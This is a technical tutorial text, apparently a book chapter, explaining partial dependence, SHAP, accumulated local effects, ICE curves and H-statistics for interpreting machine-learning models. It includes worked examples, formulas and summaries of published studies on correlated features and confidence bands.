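Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, proved that the SHAP values of an additive feature in a boosted trees model match its PD curve up to a constant shift. The other features may interact among themselves. Each tree in such a model either splits only on the additive feature or never splits on it. In the first case there is no other feature to credit, so the SHAP value is the tree's output minus a constant. In the second, the SHAP value is zero and the PD curve is flat. Adding up the trees gives the result, which holds for both the marginal and the approximately conditional version of TreeExplainer. The approximately conditional version performs the same calculation as Friedman's fast method for trees.

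A SHAP dependence plot is the usual way to make the comparison. It has one dot per row of data, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Mayer drew SHAP dependence plots and PD plots for models of 82,017 simulated insurance claims by injured workers. In the model without interactions, the dots ran exactly parallel to the PD curves. Being female raised the logarithm of the expected claim by 0.32, and so the expected claim by 38%, whatever the values of the other features. In a second model, only sex and the date of the accident were additive. Their dots still followed the PD curves, but the dots for the other features spread out vertically.

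That spread is useful because PD curves don't show it. In the running model, the dots for $x_1$ lie on its PD curve, at −2 and 2. The dots for $x_2$ lie at −0.5 and 0.5 for each value of $x_2$, so they average 0 at each value, which is the height of the flat PD curve. The dots' averages match the PD curve whenever the features are independent and missing features are filled in from their marginal distribution.

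### When the curve shows a causal effect

Drawing a PD curve involves changing an input and recording the output, so the curve shows a causal effect on the prediction. Whether it also shows a causal effect on the outcome is a separate matter. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that the PD formula is identical to the back-door adjustment formula, which Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects without an experiment:

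$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_j = z)] = \mathbb{E}_{X_{-j}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j = z,\, X_{-j}]\,\Big]$$

The left side is the average outcome if somebody set the feature to $z$ for the whole population. The right side becomes PD if the model $f$ takes the place of the inner expectation. The PD curve therefore shows the causal effect under three conditions:

- None of the other features is a consequence of the plotted feature.
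- The other features block every back-door path, which is a route that connects the plotted feature to the outcome through something that affects the plotted feature. Typically this means that they account for all common causes of the two.
- The model predicts well enough that $f$ is close to the true average outcome.

A hidden common cause violates the second condition. In the simulated subscriber data, customers' need for the product would violate it for a PD curve of bug reports. Adding features to the model does not always help. Suppose one hidden cause affects the plotted feature, another affects the outcome, and both affect a third variable. Including that third variable in the model creates a false association between the plotted feature and the outcome.

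News article titles are a fairly good case for reading a PD plot causally. Zhao and Hastie used data on 39,797 articles from the website Mashable, with 58 features, to predict how often people shared each article. Editors usually settle the title near the end, so the other features are unlikely to be consequences of it. The PD curve suggested that emotionally extreme titles, whether positive or negative, increase sharing by up to 10%, while the raw averages differed by up to 30%. The causal reading is still valid only if the 58 features cover every common cause of the title's emotion and the number of shares. A dramatic event, for example, could lead to both an emotional title and many shares.

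Distance from the city fails the first condition. In data on 506 areas around Boston, houses far from the main employment centres were more expensive than houses near them, but the PD curve for distance slopes down. Location affects crime and many of the other features, which PD holds fixed. The curve therefore suggests that people pay more for the closer of two houses in otherwise identical areas.

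A feature's PD curve and its total effect can have opposite signs. Suppose that, in a model of house prices, each kilometre from the centre lowers the predicted price by €1,000, and each burglary per thousand residents lowers it by €3,000. If moving one kilometre out also reduces burglaries by one per thousand residents, the move raises the predicted price by €2,000 in total. The PD curve still falls by €1,000 because it leaves burglaries unchanged. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) states as a general proposition that PD plots show natural direct effects, meaning the effect on the model's output when all other variables keep the values they had before the change. It also defines a total dependence plot, which includes the resulting changes in other features, but drawing one requires a causal model of how the features affect each other.

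The causal assumptions are debatable in many cases. Zhao and Hastie also plotted house prices in the Boston data against air pollution, assuming that pollution does not cause any of the other features. Prices hardly changed until pollution reached a high level, then dropped. But one of the other features is the share of poorer residents, and if dirty air drives richer households away, that share is partly a consequence of pollution. Zhao and Hastie describe their causal assumptions as subjective judgements and say the drop needs further investigation.

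The third condition, a good model, is also easy to overlook. Zhao and Hastie fitted three kinds of model to data on 398 cars to predict fuel economy, then plotted the effect of acceleration for each. All three curves showed a small effect, but its direction differed between models. Zhao and Hastie recommend using PD curves to suggest causal hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses in a carefully designed study.

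### Confidence bands for curves about the data

A PD curve computed from every row of a dataset is an exact description of what the model does on average over those rows. Scientists often want it to describe the relationship in the data instead. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data Generating Process*, define the target as the PD curve of the true average outcome, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$. A fitted model's curve can differ from this target for three reasons:

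- Bias: the training procedure is systematically wrong, as when it fits straight lines to a curved relationship.
- Model variance: another training sample would have produced another model.
- Estimation variance: the analyst averages over a limited number of rows.

The variance of the estimate falls in proportion to $1/n$, and for a feature without interactions, sampling error only moves the curve up or down. In the running model, the estimate for $x_1$ is $2z + \overline{x_2x_3}$, where the bar is the average over the sampled rows, so the slope is always right. The estimate for $x_2$ is $2\bar{x}_1 + z\,\bar{x}_3$, and its slope is the sample average of $x_3$. With 100 rows, that average is typically about 0.1 away from zero, so the curve is slightly tilted when it should be flat. Subtracting each curve's average height before comparing curves removes the vertical shifts.

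Model variance is often much larger. Heiß and colleagues trained tuned boosted trees on simulated datasets of 1,250 rows and plotted a feature that had an interaction. About 96% of the variance in the curve came from differences between the fitted models. A band that treats the model as fixed omits this variance, so it can be too narrow.

Molnar and colleagues therefore refit the model:

1. Draw about 63% of the rows at random, without replacement, and train the model on them.
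2. Compute the PD curve on the remaining rows, with the same grid every time.
3. Repeat until there are about 15 curves.
4. At each grid value, average the curves and compute their variance, $s^2(z)$.

With $m$ refits, $n_1$ training rows and $n_2$ remaining rows, the 95% band is

$$\overline{\mathrm{PD}}(z) \pm t\,\sqrt{\Big(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{n_2}{n_1}\Big)\, s^2(z)}$$

where $t$ comes from the t-distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom and is about 2.14 for 15 refits. The term $n_2/n_1$ is the Nadeau–Bengio correction for the training rows that the refits share. For 15 refits with this split, it makes the band about three times as wide.

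The researchers tested the bands on simulated data with linear models, single trees and random forests, drawing the training rows both with and without replacement. Uncorrected bands contained their target only 33% to 59% of the time, depending on the setting. Corrected bands contained it 80% to 98% of the time, still often short of 95%. Refitting more than about 20 times doesn't help, because the formula then narrows the band even though the data contain no further information.

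In another test, with a correctly specified linear model, refitting gave 95% coverage. Bands calculated from the uncertainty of the model's coefficients gave only about 35%, because they left out estimation variance. The coefficient bands are better for most purposes than this comparison suggests, because estimation variance in a linear model only shifts the curve vertically, and readers usually care about its slope.

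Refitting a model can change how its curve should be read. Molnar and colleagues predicted heart disease in 918 patients with a random forest and plotted a conditional version of the curve for age. The curve from a single forest had a bump at around age 50. After 15 refits, the bump was smoother and the band around the curve was wider, so part of the bump came from fitting that one forest. The steep rise at around 55 appeared in both plots.

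The confidence bands apply to each grid value separately, so a 95% band can miss the curve somewhere more than 5% of the time. They also don't account for bias, because they cover the average curve that the training procedure would produce over many samples, rather than the true curve. For example, a linear regression fitted to a U-shaped relationship can have a narrow band around a flat line. When features are strongly correlated, the true curve may not exist, because computing it would require average outcomes for combinations that may never occur, such as people who are 2 metres tall and weigh 48 kilograms.

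## Drawing feature effects when features are correlated

If a feature is correlated with others, its PD curve includes predictions for combinations of feature values that never occur in the data. The model has to extrapolate to make those predictions, so the average can produce a curve whose shape doesn't match how the predictions change for any real row.

Suppose $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. The model predicts $x_1 + x_2$, plus 10 wherever the two features differ by more than 0.5. No real row gets the extra 10, so held-out data would not reveal it, but it dominates the PD curve for $x_1$. At $x_1 = 0$, $x_1 + x_2$ averages 0.5, and half the rows have an $x_2$ above 0.5, which adds 5 to the average, so the curve is at 5.5. At $x_1 = 0.5$, no value of $x_2$ is more than 0.5 away, so the curve is at 1.0. At $x_1 = 1$, half the rows get the extra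 10 again, and the curve is at 6.5.

| Curve for $x_1$ | At 0 | At 0.5 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 5.5 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| Marginal plot | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Accumulated local effects | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The marginal plot, the simpler curve that Friedman rejected, shows the average prediction among rows whose value of the feature is close to the plotted value. Its name is confusing because it uses the conditional distribution, not the marginal one. It avoids impossible rows, but here it rises by 2 because $x_2$ rises with $x_1$.

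*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley and Zhu, 2016) introduced accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both problems. ALE also uses only nearby rows, but it averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions. The ALE curve for $x_1$ rises by 1, which is what $x_1$ contributes to the sum.

### How to compute an ALE curve

For a model with a derivative, the definition is

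$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(x) = \int_{z_0}^{x} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial X_j}\,\middle|\,X_j = z\right] dz \;-\; c$$

where $z_0$ is the feature's lowest value and $c$ is the constant that makes the curve average zero over the data. The derivative is the local effect, meaning the rate at which one row's prediction changes with the feature. The expectation averages it over the rows that have $X_j = z$, and the integral adds up the averages from left to right. In the example, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 1 at every real row, so the integral rises by 1.

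Many models, such as decision trees, have no useful derivative. The estimator therefore uses differences in prediction across narrow bins:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ALE}}_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\, x_j^{(i)} \in (z_{k-1},\, z_k]} \left[ f\big(z_k, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big) - f\big(z_{k-1}, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big) \right] - c$$

Here $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ are the edges of bin $k$, $n_k$ is the number of rows in it, and $k(x)$ is the bin that contains $x$. The steps are:

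1. Divide the feature's range into $K$ bins at its quantiles, so that each bin has about the same number of rows.
2. For each row, predict once with the feature at the upper edge of the row's bin and once with it at the lower edge. Leave the other features alone, and subtract.
3. Average the differences within each bin.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the rows.

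The subtraction in step 2 separates the effects of correlated features. Both predictions for a row use the same value of $x_2$, so whatever $x_2$ adds by itself cancels out.

The four apartments from the PD example show the arithmetic. Their predicted prices, in thousands of euros, rise by 4 per square metre, or by 5 near a park. With two bins, the calculation for area is:

| Bin | Apartments | Differences | Average | Running total |
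|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 50 m² | A (no park), B (park) | 80, 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 50 to 100 m² | C (no park), D (park) | 200, 250 | 225 | 315 |

To centre the curve, the estimator gives each row the running total at the upper edge of its bin, then subtracts the average of these values from the whole curve. The average of 90, 90, 315 and 315 is 202.5, so the centred curve passes through −202.5, −112.5 and 112.5. It rises by 315, the same amount as the PD curve, because half the apartments in each bin are near a park, the same share as in the whole dataset.

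The calculation took eight predictions, two for each row, and would take eight with any number of bins. A PD curve with 50 grid values needs 25 times as many predictions as an ALE curve.

If the model is a sum of separate functions of the features, the ALE curve for each feature recovers its function up to a vertical shift, however strongly the features are correlated. Apley and Zhu call this additive recovery. PD also has this property, but marginal plots don't. However, a flexible model fitted to data may be additive only where there were data, in which case PD may not recover the functions.

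PD and ALE can differ even without extrapolation errors if the model contains a product. Take $f = x_1x_2$, where both features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. The PD curve for $x_1$ is flat at zero. The local effect of $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages $\rho x_1$ among rows with a given $x_1$, so the ALE curve is $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$. With a positive correlation, this curve is U-shaped because raising $x_1$ tends to raise predictions for rows with a high $x_1$, where $x_2$ is usually positive, and lower them for rows with a low $x_1$, where $x_2$ is usually negative. Apley and Zhu think it is unclear which curve is more meaningful, since nobody should interpret either feature alone when the interaction is so strong. According to the chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* in Molnar's textbook, ALE curves for a linear regression with a product term can bend and so fail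 to match its coefficients.

### Trees, neural networks and bicycle rentals

Ordinary training produces milder versions of the jump of 10 outside the data. Apley and Zhu generated 200 points close to the line $x_2 = x_1$, with a little random scatter in both features, and set the outcome to exactly $x_1 + x_2^2$. They then fitted a decision tree with about 100 leaves, a size chosen by cross-validation. The PD curve for $x_1$ was much too high at low values. The tree had no data where $x_1$ is low and $x_2$ is high, and its splits happened to assign large predictions there. The PD curve for $x_2$ was too low at low values because of the opposite corner, where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low. The marginal plots for the two features were nearly identical, and each mixed both effects. The ALE curves were close to the true effects, a line for $x_1$ and a parabola for $x_2$.

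Neural networks had the same problem. Apley and Zhu added noise to the outcome, drew 50 new datasets of 200 points and fitted a network to each. The networks were about as accurate as the noise allowed, explaining roughly 97% of the variance in cross-validation. The ALE curves were close to the truth in all 50 repetitions, but many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful. Good test accuracy therefore doesn't ensure that a PD curve is accurate, because test rows come from the same narrow band as the training rows.

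Apley and Zhu trained a network on real data from 17,393 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The network's 11 features included the month, the air temperature and the "feeling temperature", which also reflects humidity and breeze. In the ALE curve, predicted rentals rise with feeling temperature up to about 26°C and then fall. In the PD curve for the same network, they keep rising above 40°C. To compute the right end of the PD curve, the program gives every hour a feeling temperature above 40°C, including January nights whose recorded air temperature is near freezing.

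Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense about cycling in the heat. That is weaker evidence than the simulations provide, since nobody knows the true effect. PD and ALE curves can also have similar shapes, as they do for temperature and humidity in the bicycle data in Interpretable Machine Learning's lecture slides, *Accumulated Local Effect (ALE) plot*. Molnar has also found in his own work that the two are often alike despite correlation. His rule of thumb is to draw both, read the PD curve if they agree, because its meaning is simpler, and rely on ALE if they don't.

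Sometimes an analyst needs to know how the model behaves outside the data, for example when they expect future inputs to differ from it. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* recommends simulating the expected inputs and computing ALE on them. The analyst then decides which unusual rows to include, whereas PD includes every combination automatically.

### What an ALE curve does not show

Apley and Zhu warn that, when features are strongly correlated, an ALE curve does not show how one row's prediction would change if that feature moved across its whole range while the others stayed fixed. In the opening example, the row (0, 0) has a prediction of 0. Raising its $x_1$ to 1 and leaving $x_2$ at 0 gives a prediction of 11, but the ALE curve rises by only 1.

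Each part of the curve describes the effect of small changes to rows whose $x_1$ values are already in that part of the range. Near $x_1 = 0.2$, a small increase in $x_1$ raises the prediction at a rate of 1, and near $x_1 = 0.8$ it does the same for a different set of rows. Accumulation joins these local effects into one line that is easier to read, but the line does not follow any single row across the range of $x_1$. This caveat holds even if the true relationship is additive, because the fitted model is unreliable far from the data. It also applies to PD curves.

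An ALE curve also describes the model rather than the relationship in the data. If two features are equal in every row, the models $2x_1$, $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_2$ make identical predictions on the data, so the data cannot show which model is right. Yet their ALE curves for $x_1$ have slopes of 2, 1 and 0. If the features also always change together in practice, the effect of changing both is more useful, and increasing both by 1 raises the prediction of all three models by 2.

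### Bins, categories and sparse regions

The three models have different ALE curves because ALE moves each row slightly away from the line $x_2 = x_1$. ALE still extrapolates, but by no more than the width of a bin, so the bins must be narrow enough. Suppose the model adds 10 only where $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$ by more than 0.5. With a single bin from 0 to 1, half the rows get the extra 10 when moved to the upper edge and none do when moved to the lower edge, so the curve rises by 6 instead of 1. Two equal bins are enough to correct this.

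Very narrow bins contain few rows, which makes the curve noisy. Using fewer bins smooths the curve but can hide real bends in the model. Apley and Zhu used 100 bins for the bicycle data, with about 174 hourly rows in each. There is no perfect number, so it helps to redraw the curve with half and twice as many bins and see which parts of its shape remain.

Quantile bins give every average the same number of rows, but their widths can differ greatly. If most incomes in a dataset are low and a few are enormous, the last bin may cover most of the horizontal axis. The curve there is one straight segment, and computing it involves replacing people's incomes with values far from their actual ones. Marks along the axis, as on a PD plot, make such segments easy to spot.

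Quantile bins also take no account of how much the local effects vary within a bin, as *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (2023) points out. Later methods try to improve on them:

- Differential ALE (DALE) uses the model's derivative at each actual row instead of moving the row to the edges of its bin. Wide bins then cause no extrapolation, and the analyst can change the bins without running the model again. It works only for models with derivatives.
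- *RHALE* (2023) chooses bins of varying width automatically. It widens a bin while the local effects inside it stay roughly constant, and uses narrower bins where they change.
- *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models* (2025) places a small cube around each row, runs the model at the corners and fits a linear regression to get the slope. With $p$ features and an edge length of $\delta$, the corners are closer to the row than ALE's largest possible move if $\delta$ is less than $2/\sqrt{p}$ times the width of the bin. A cube has $2^p$ corners, which is 1,024 for 10 features.

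A categorical feature such as the season needs an order before ALE can take differences between neighbouring categories. A bad order reintroduces extrapolation. Alphabetical order, for example, puts summer next to winter, so ALE would relabel freezing January days as summer days. Apley and Zhu place categories next to each other if their rows have similar values of the other features. For each pair of categories, they measure how much the distribution of every other feature differs, typically by the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and add up these distances. Multidimensional scaling then arranges the categories along a line so that similar ones are close together. The order affects the result, so *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* advises using a natural order where one exists.

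Sparse regions are a greater problem for a two-feature ALE surface, which shows only the interaction between the features. If the features are correlated, many cells of the grid contain no rows. Apley and Zhu's software fills each empty cell with a weighted average of the values in the nearest cells that have data, and can mark it with a black rectangle. Apley and Zhu prove that when an empty cell lies outside the region the data enclose, the value used to fill it doesn't change the surface inside that region.

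### Which rows to use

Analysts can compute a PD or ALE curve on training data or held-out data. Unlike permutation importance, these curves don't use the outcomes, so the reason to prefer held-out data is less obvious, and practitioners disagree about whether to use it.

Heiß and colleagues tackled the question by dividing the error of an estimated curve into four components. Three of them are familiar from confidence bands for PD: model bias, model variance and estimation variance. The fourth, estimation bias, is the average gap between the curve computed from a sample of rows and the fitted model's exact curve. The expected squared error at any point on the curve is then

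$$(\text{model bias} + \text{estimation bias})^2 + \text{model variance} + \text{estimation variance}$$

With fresh rows, PD has no estimation bias. ALE has some, because its bins have a finite width and some may be empty. Its estimation variance is also more sensitive to the number of rows, since each average uses only the rows in one bin. For a fixed set of bins that all contain data, the variance that remains once each row's bin is known is

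$$\sum_{k \le k(x)} \frac{\sigma_k^2}{n_k}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the differences within bin $k$ for the fitted model. This is zero if the model has no interactions involving the feature, because every row in a bin then has the same difference.

Heiß and colleagues simulated three data settings, so they knew the true functions. One was $x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$, with a correlation of 0.9 between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Another was a standard test function with five relevant, independent features, and the third was a physics formula for interfering waves. They fitted boosted trees (with the XGBoost software) and additive spline models that included pairwise interactions. They tuned one version of each model properly and made another overfit deliberately. They repeated every combination 30 times with new data, and computed the curves in three ways:

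- Training data: train on all the rows and compute the curve on the same rows.
- Validation data: train on 80% of the rows and compute the curve on the other 20%.
- Cross-validation: split the rows into five parts, compute a curve on each part with a model trained on the other four, and average the five curves.

For the overfitted boosted trees in the correlated setting, with 1,250 rows, the variance of the curves was:

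| | Training data | Validation data | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE for $x_1$ | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| ALE for $x_2$ | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| PD for $x_2$ | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

ALE did so badly on the validation set because it had only 250 rows for about 100 bins, or two or three rows per bin. PD uses every row at every grid value, so it was barely affected. Cross-validation also uses small sets, but averaging five curves reduces both the model variance and the estimation variance. The differences were much smaller for properly tuned trees, where the ALE variance for $x_2$ was 0.012 on training data and 0.028 on validation data.

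Heiß and colleagues found that using training data did not systematically bias PD curves, although this is the usual worry with overfitted models. For ALE with few rows, the bias was often lower on training data because fewer bins were empty. They recommend using the training data, or cross-validation if the model may be overfitted. A small validation set is a poor choice, especially for ALE.

This advice comes from simulations with few features and two types of model. The theory covers only data not used for training, so the finding that training data are safe to use is empirical. Heiß and colleagues did not study cases where new data differ from the training data. Some of their variance estimates for ALE were also unstable, with the estimation variance exceeding the total variance.

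The same simulations show how much error extrapolation can cause. In the correlated setting with 1,250 rows, the properly tuned boosted trees had a mean squared error of 0.28 for the PD curve of $x_1$, compared with 0.016 for the ALE curve, both on training data. Nearly all of the PD error was bias, and with 10,000 rows it was still about 0.18. The tuned spline model, which could represent the true function, had a PD error of 0.005. PD can therefore work well with correlated features if the model extrapolates correctly, but ordinary test accuracy doesn't show whether it does.

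### Importance from the spread of a curve

A curve that stays close to its average indicates a small effect, and a curve that moves far from it indicates a large one. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, turn this into an importance score by taking the variance of the ALE curve over the rows:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\mathrm{ALE}_j(X_j)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \widehat{\mathrm{ALE}}_j\big(x_j^{(i)}\big)^2$$

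This score gives common feature values more weight than rare ones, unlike scores that use the unweighted heights of a PD curve. The square root puts the score in the units of the prediction. In the opening example, the score is 0.29 for the ALE curve of $x_1$ but 1.47 for the PD curve, whose spread comes mostly from rows that cannot exist.

This score measures only the feature's average effect. In the running model, $f = 2x_1 + x_2x_3$, the ALE curves for $x_2$ and $x_3$ are flat, as the PD curves were, so the variances are 4, 0 and 0. Zhu and Apley therefore propose a second score that includes interactions. It keeps the differences within each bin separate instead of averaging them, and joins one from each bin into a path. This produces many curves for one feature, and the score is the variance over all of them. If the features of the running model are continuous with mean 0 and variance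 1, and the paths are centred at 0, each path for $x_2$ is a straight line whose slope is a value of $x_3$. Some paths rise and others fall, and the variance over all of them is 1. The three scores are then 4, 1 and 1, half the permutation importances of 8, 2 and 2.

The score depends on which differences the program joins. The simplest method joins the smallest difference in every bin, then the second smallest, and so on. This exaggerates noise, because all the accidentally low differences end up in one path. A better method joins differences from rows whose other features are similar, especially the features that seem to interact with the one being scored. For a random forest in one simulation, the square root of an irrelevant feature's score was 0.21 with the simple method and 0.04 with the better one. With either method, the score is never lower than the variance of the ALE curve, and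 Zhu and Apley prove that the two are equal only if the feature has no interactions.

Zhu and Apley compared these ALE scores with permutation importance and with the average squared SHAP value, using marginal filling-in. They fitted 100 neural networks to separate samples of 200 points near the line $x_2 = x_1$. The true function was $x_1 + x_2^2$, for which the two features should get nearly equal scores. On average, every method gave the two features roughly equal scores, but the SHAP and permutation scores varied far more between networks than the ALE scores. The worst case for SHAP was 0.689 for $x_1$ and 0.005 for $x_2$, compared with 0.202 and 0.379 for ALE.

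A larger sample did not solve the problem for tree models. In a simulation with 10,000 rows, $x_2$ and $x_3$ had a correlation of 0.9 and equally large effects of their own. But $x_2$ also interacted strongly with $x_1$, so it should have ranked higher. For a random forest, permutation importance and SHAP both ranked $x_3$ above $x_2$, while the ALE score with interactions ranked them correctly. All three methods ranked the features correctly for a neural network that was fitted to the same data and was about equally accurate.

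The correct ranking in these tests assumes that a feature's score in an additive model should depend only on its own function, whatever its correlations. Zhu and Apley defend this choice, but others could reject it. Someone who wants to know what a measurement adds to the others would want a lower score for a feature with a close substitute. Like mean absolute SHAP, the ALE scores describe the model's output, not its accuracy.

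They are much faster to compute than the alternatives. On a laptop, they took up to about 3 seconds per feature, compared with 10 seconds to a minute for permutation importance with 50 shuffles and 12 to 40 minutes for SHAP values estimated by sampling.

Comparing the two ALE scores also shows which features have strong interactions. In a network that predicted the logarithm of hourly bicycle rentals, the working-day indicator scored only 0.09 for its average effect but 0.56 when interactions were included, the second-highest such score among ten features. Its strongest interaction was with the hour, because the morning and evening rush-hour peaks disappear on days off.

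## Finding the interactions that an average curve hides

PD and ALE curves average over many rows, so opposite effects can cancel. In the running model, $f = 2x_1 + x_2x_3$, the curve for $x_2$ is flat because the prediction rises with $x_2$ where $x_3 = +1$ and falls where $x_3 = -1$.

### One curve for each row

The simplest remedy is to draw the curves before averaging them, as Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how one row's prediction changes as one feature varies:

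1. Take one row and set the feature to each value on a grid, leaving the row's other features alone.
2. Run the model at each value and join the predictions with a line.
3. Mark the feature's actual value in that row with a dot.
4. Do the same for the other rows, or for a random sample if the plot gets crowded.

A PD curve already requires all these predictions, so the ICE curves cost nothing extra. For $x_2$ in the running model, there are four different curves:

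| Rows | Prediction at $x_2 = -1$ | Prediction at $x_2 = +1$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = -1$, $x_3 = -1$ | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| $x_1 = -1$, $x_3 = +1$ | −3 | −1 | +2 |
| $x_1 = +1$, $x_3 = -1$ | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| $x_1 = +1$, $x_3 = +1$ | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Average (the PD curve) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With hundreds of curves at different heights, differences in slope are hard to see. A centred ICE plot subtracts each curve's value at a reference point $z_0$, usually the feature's lowest value, so that all the curves start from zero. If the feature has no interactions, the model has the form $g(x_j) + h(x_{-j})$, and each centred curve is

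$$f(z, x_{-j}) - f(z_0, x_{-j}) = g(z) - g(z_0)$$

If a feature has no interactions in the model, centring removes the effect of the other features, so every row has the same centred curve. Any spread in the centred curves must come from an interaction. Spread in the uncentred curves shows only that other features affect the prediction. The centred curves for $x_1$ all rise by 4, while those for $x_2$ end at either +2 or −2.

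Goldstein and colleagues used the plot on data from a depression trial in which 156 patients received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. They fitted a flexible model that predicted each patient's symptoms after 15 weeks from the treatment and 37 other features. The PD curve for treatment was flat, but in the centred ICE plot, switching from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by between −3 and +3 points, a clinically important range. Colouring the curves by marital status showed that the model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

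A flexible model can also learn interactions from noise. To check for this, Goldstein and colleagues fitted a model without interactions between treatment and the other features. They made 19 artificial datasets by randomly flipping the signs of this model's errors and adding them back to its predictions. They then refitted the flexible model to each artificial dataset and hid the real plot among the 19 resulting plots. A viewer who picks out the real plot has evidence of an interaction at the 5% level. The depression plot was easy to pick out, but the evidence was much weaker for a plot of wine quality against acidity.

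ICE curves extrapolate just as PD curves do. In the wine data, the curves for many low-alcohol wines turned upwards at high pH, where the data contained no such wines. The dots help a reader notice this.

### Measuring the strength of an interaction

An ICE plot shows that a feature interacts with something, but an analyst has to guess which feature to colour the curves by. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, introduced a score for each pair of features, the H-statistic. If features $j$ and $k$ don't interact, their joint PD surface is the sum of their separate PD curves. The statistic measures how much of the surface the sum misses:

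$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \big[\mathrm{PD}_{jk}(x_j^{(i)}, x_k^{(i)}) - \mathrm{PD}_j(x_j^{(i)}) - \mathrm{PD}_k(x_k^{(i)})\big]^2}{\sum_i \mathrm{PD}_{jk}(x_j^{(i)}, x_k^{(i)})^2}$$

Here we subtract the average from every PD function. In the running model, the surface for $x_2$ and $x_3$ is $x_2x_3$ and their separate curves are both flat, so $H^2 = 1$. The surface for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $2x_1$, which equals the curve for $x_1$, so $H^2 = 0$.

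With 20 features, there are 190 pairs to check. A second version of the statistic reduces the work by testing one feature against all the others together. It replaces $\mathrm{PD}_{jk}$ with the model itself and $\mathrm{PD}_k$ with the PD function of all features except $j$. For $x_2$ this gives 0.2, because the product accounts for 1 of the 5 units of variance in the model's output. Only features that score well above zero then need a pair-by-pair check.

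$H$ can be high for a pair of features even when their interaction matters little. With $f = 2x_1 + 0.01x_2x_3$, the product hardly affects any prediction, but $H^2$ for $x_2$ and $x_3$ is still 1. To find influential interactions, Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model instead, which gives 0.2 for the original model and 0.000025 for this one.

The ordinary version also changes when the interaction does not. Adding $3x_2 + 3x_3$ to the running model does not change the product term but lowers $H^2$ from 1 to 1/19, or about 0.05. Simulations in *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) likewise showed that shrinking one feature's separate effect made its interaction look stronger. This may explain a result that *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports for boosted trees on a standard simulated dataset, where the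 true interaction ranked below two pairs made up entirely of irrelevant features. Irrelevant features have almost no joint effect, so the statistic for these pairs is one tiny number divided by another.

Correlation between features can distort the ranking of interactions. In another simulation by Herbinger and colleagues, the statistic ranked one of two equally strong interactions lower once its two features had a correlation of about 0.9. Correlation can also lead the fitted model to contain interactions that the true relationship does not. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal in the data, so are $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$, and a model can learn the product instead of the square with little loss of accuracy.

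Friedman and Popescu estimate how large $H$ can get by chance by computing it on many artificial datasets without interactions. They fit an additive model, then create each dataset by shuffling the model's errors among the rows and adding them to its predictions to get new outcomes. They refit the full model to each dataset before computing $H$.

### Plotting two features together

Once an analyst has found a pair of features that interact, a two-feature PD plot shows the form of the interaction by giving the average prediction for each combination of their values. For $x_2$ and $x_3$, the average prediction is +1 where their signs agree and −1 where they differ.

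The surface also includes the features' separate effects, which can obscure a weaker interaction. The surface for $x_1$ and $x_2$ slopes steeply although the two don't interact. Second-order ALE, which Apley and Zhu defined along with the one-feature curve, removes the separate effects. It divides the plane into cells. For a row in the cell where $x_j$ runs from $a$ to $b$ and $x_k$ from $c$ to $d$, it computes

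$$\big[f(b, d) - f(a, d)\big] - \big[f(b, c) - f(a, c)\big]$$

with the row's other features left alone. This is the change in the effect of $x_j$ when $x_k$ moves from $c$ to $d$. The method averages it within each cell, adds up the averages across the cells in both directions, and subtracts what remains of each feature's separate effect and the overall mean.

With one cell from −1 to +1 in each direction, the difference for $x_2$ and $x_3$ is $2 - (-2) = 4$ in every row. After the subtractions, the surface is exactly $x_2x_3$. For $x_1$ and $x_2$, the difference is $4 - 4 = 0$, so the surface is flat. The method uses only the rows in each cell, so it extrapolates much less than a PD surface when the features are correlated. To get the joint effect, a reader has to add the two one-feature curves back.

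Two-feature plots can miss interactions among three features. If the model were $x_1x_2x_3$, every one-feature curve and every two-feature surface would be flat. The ICE curves would still spread out, and the H-statistic of each feature against all the others would be 1.

### Splitting the data into regions

Regional methods try to divide the rows into a few groups so that a single curve describes every row in a group well. In the running model, the groups are the rows with $x_3 = +1$ and those with $x_3 = -1$. REPID (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio) uses a decision tree to find such groups for one feature at a time.

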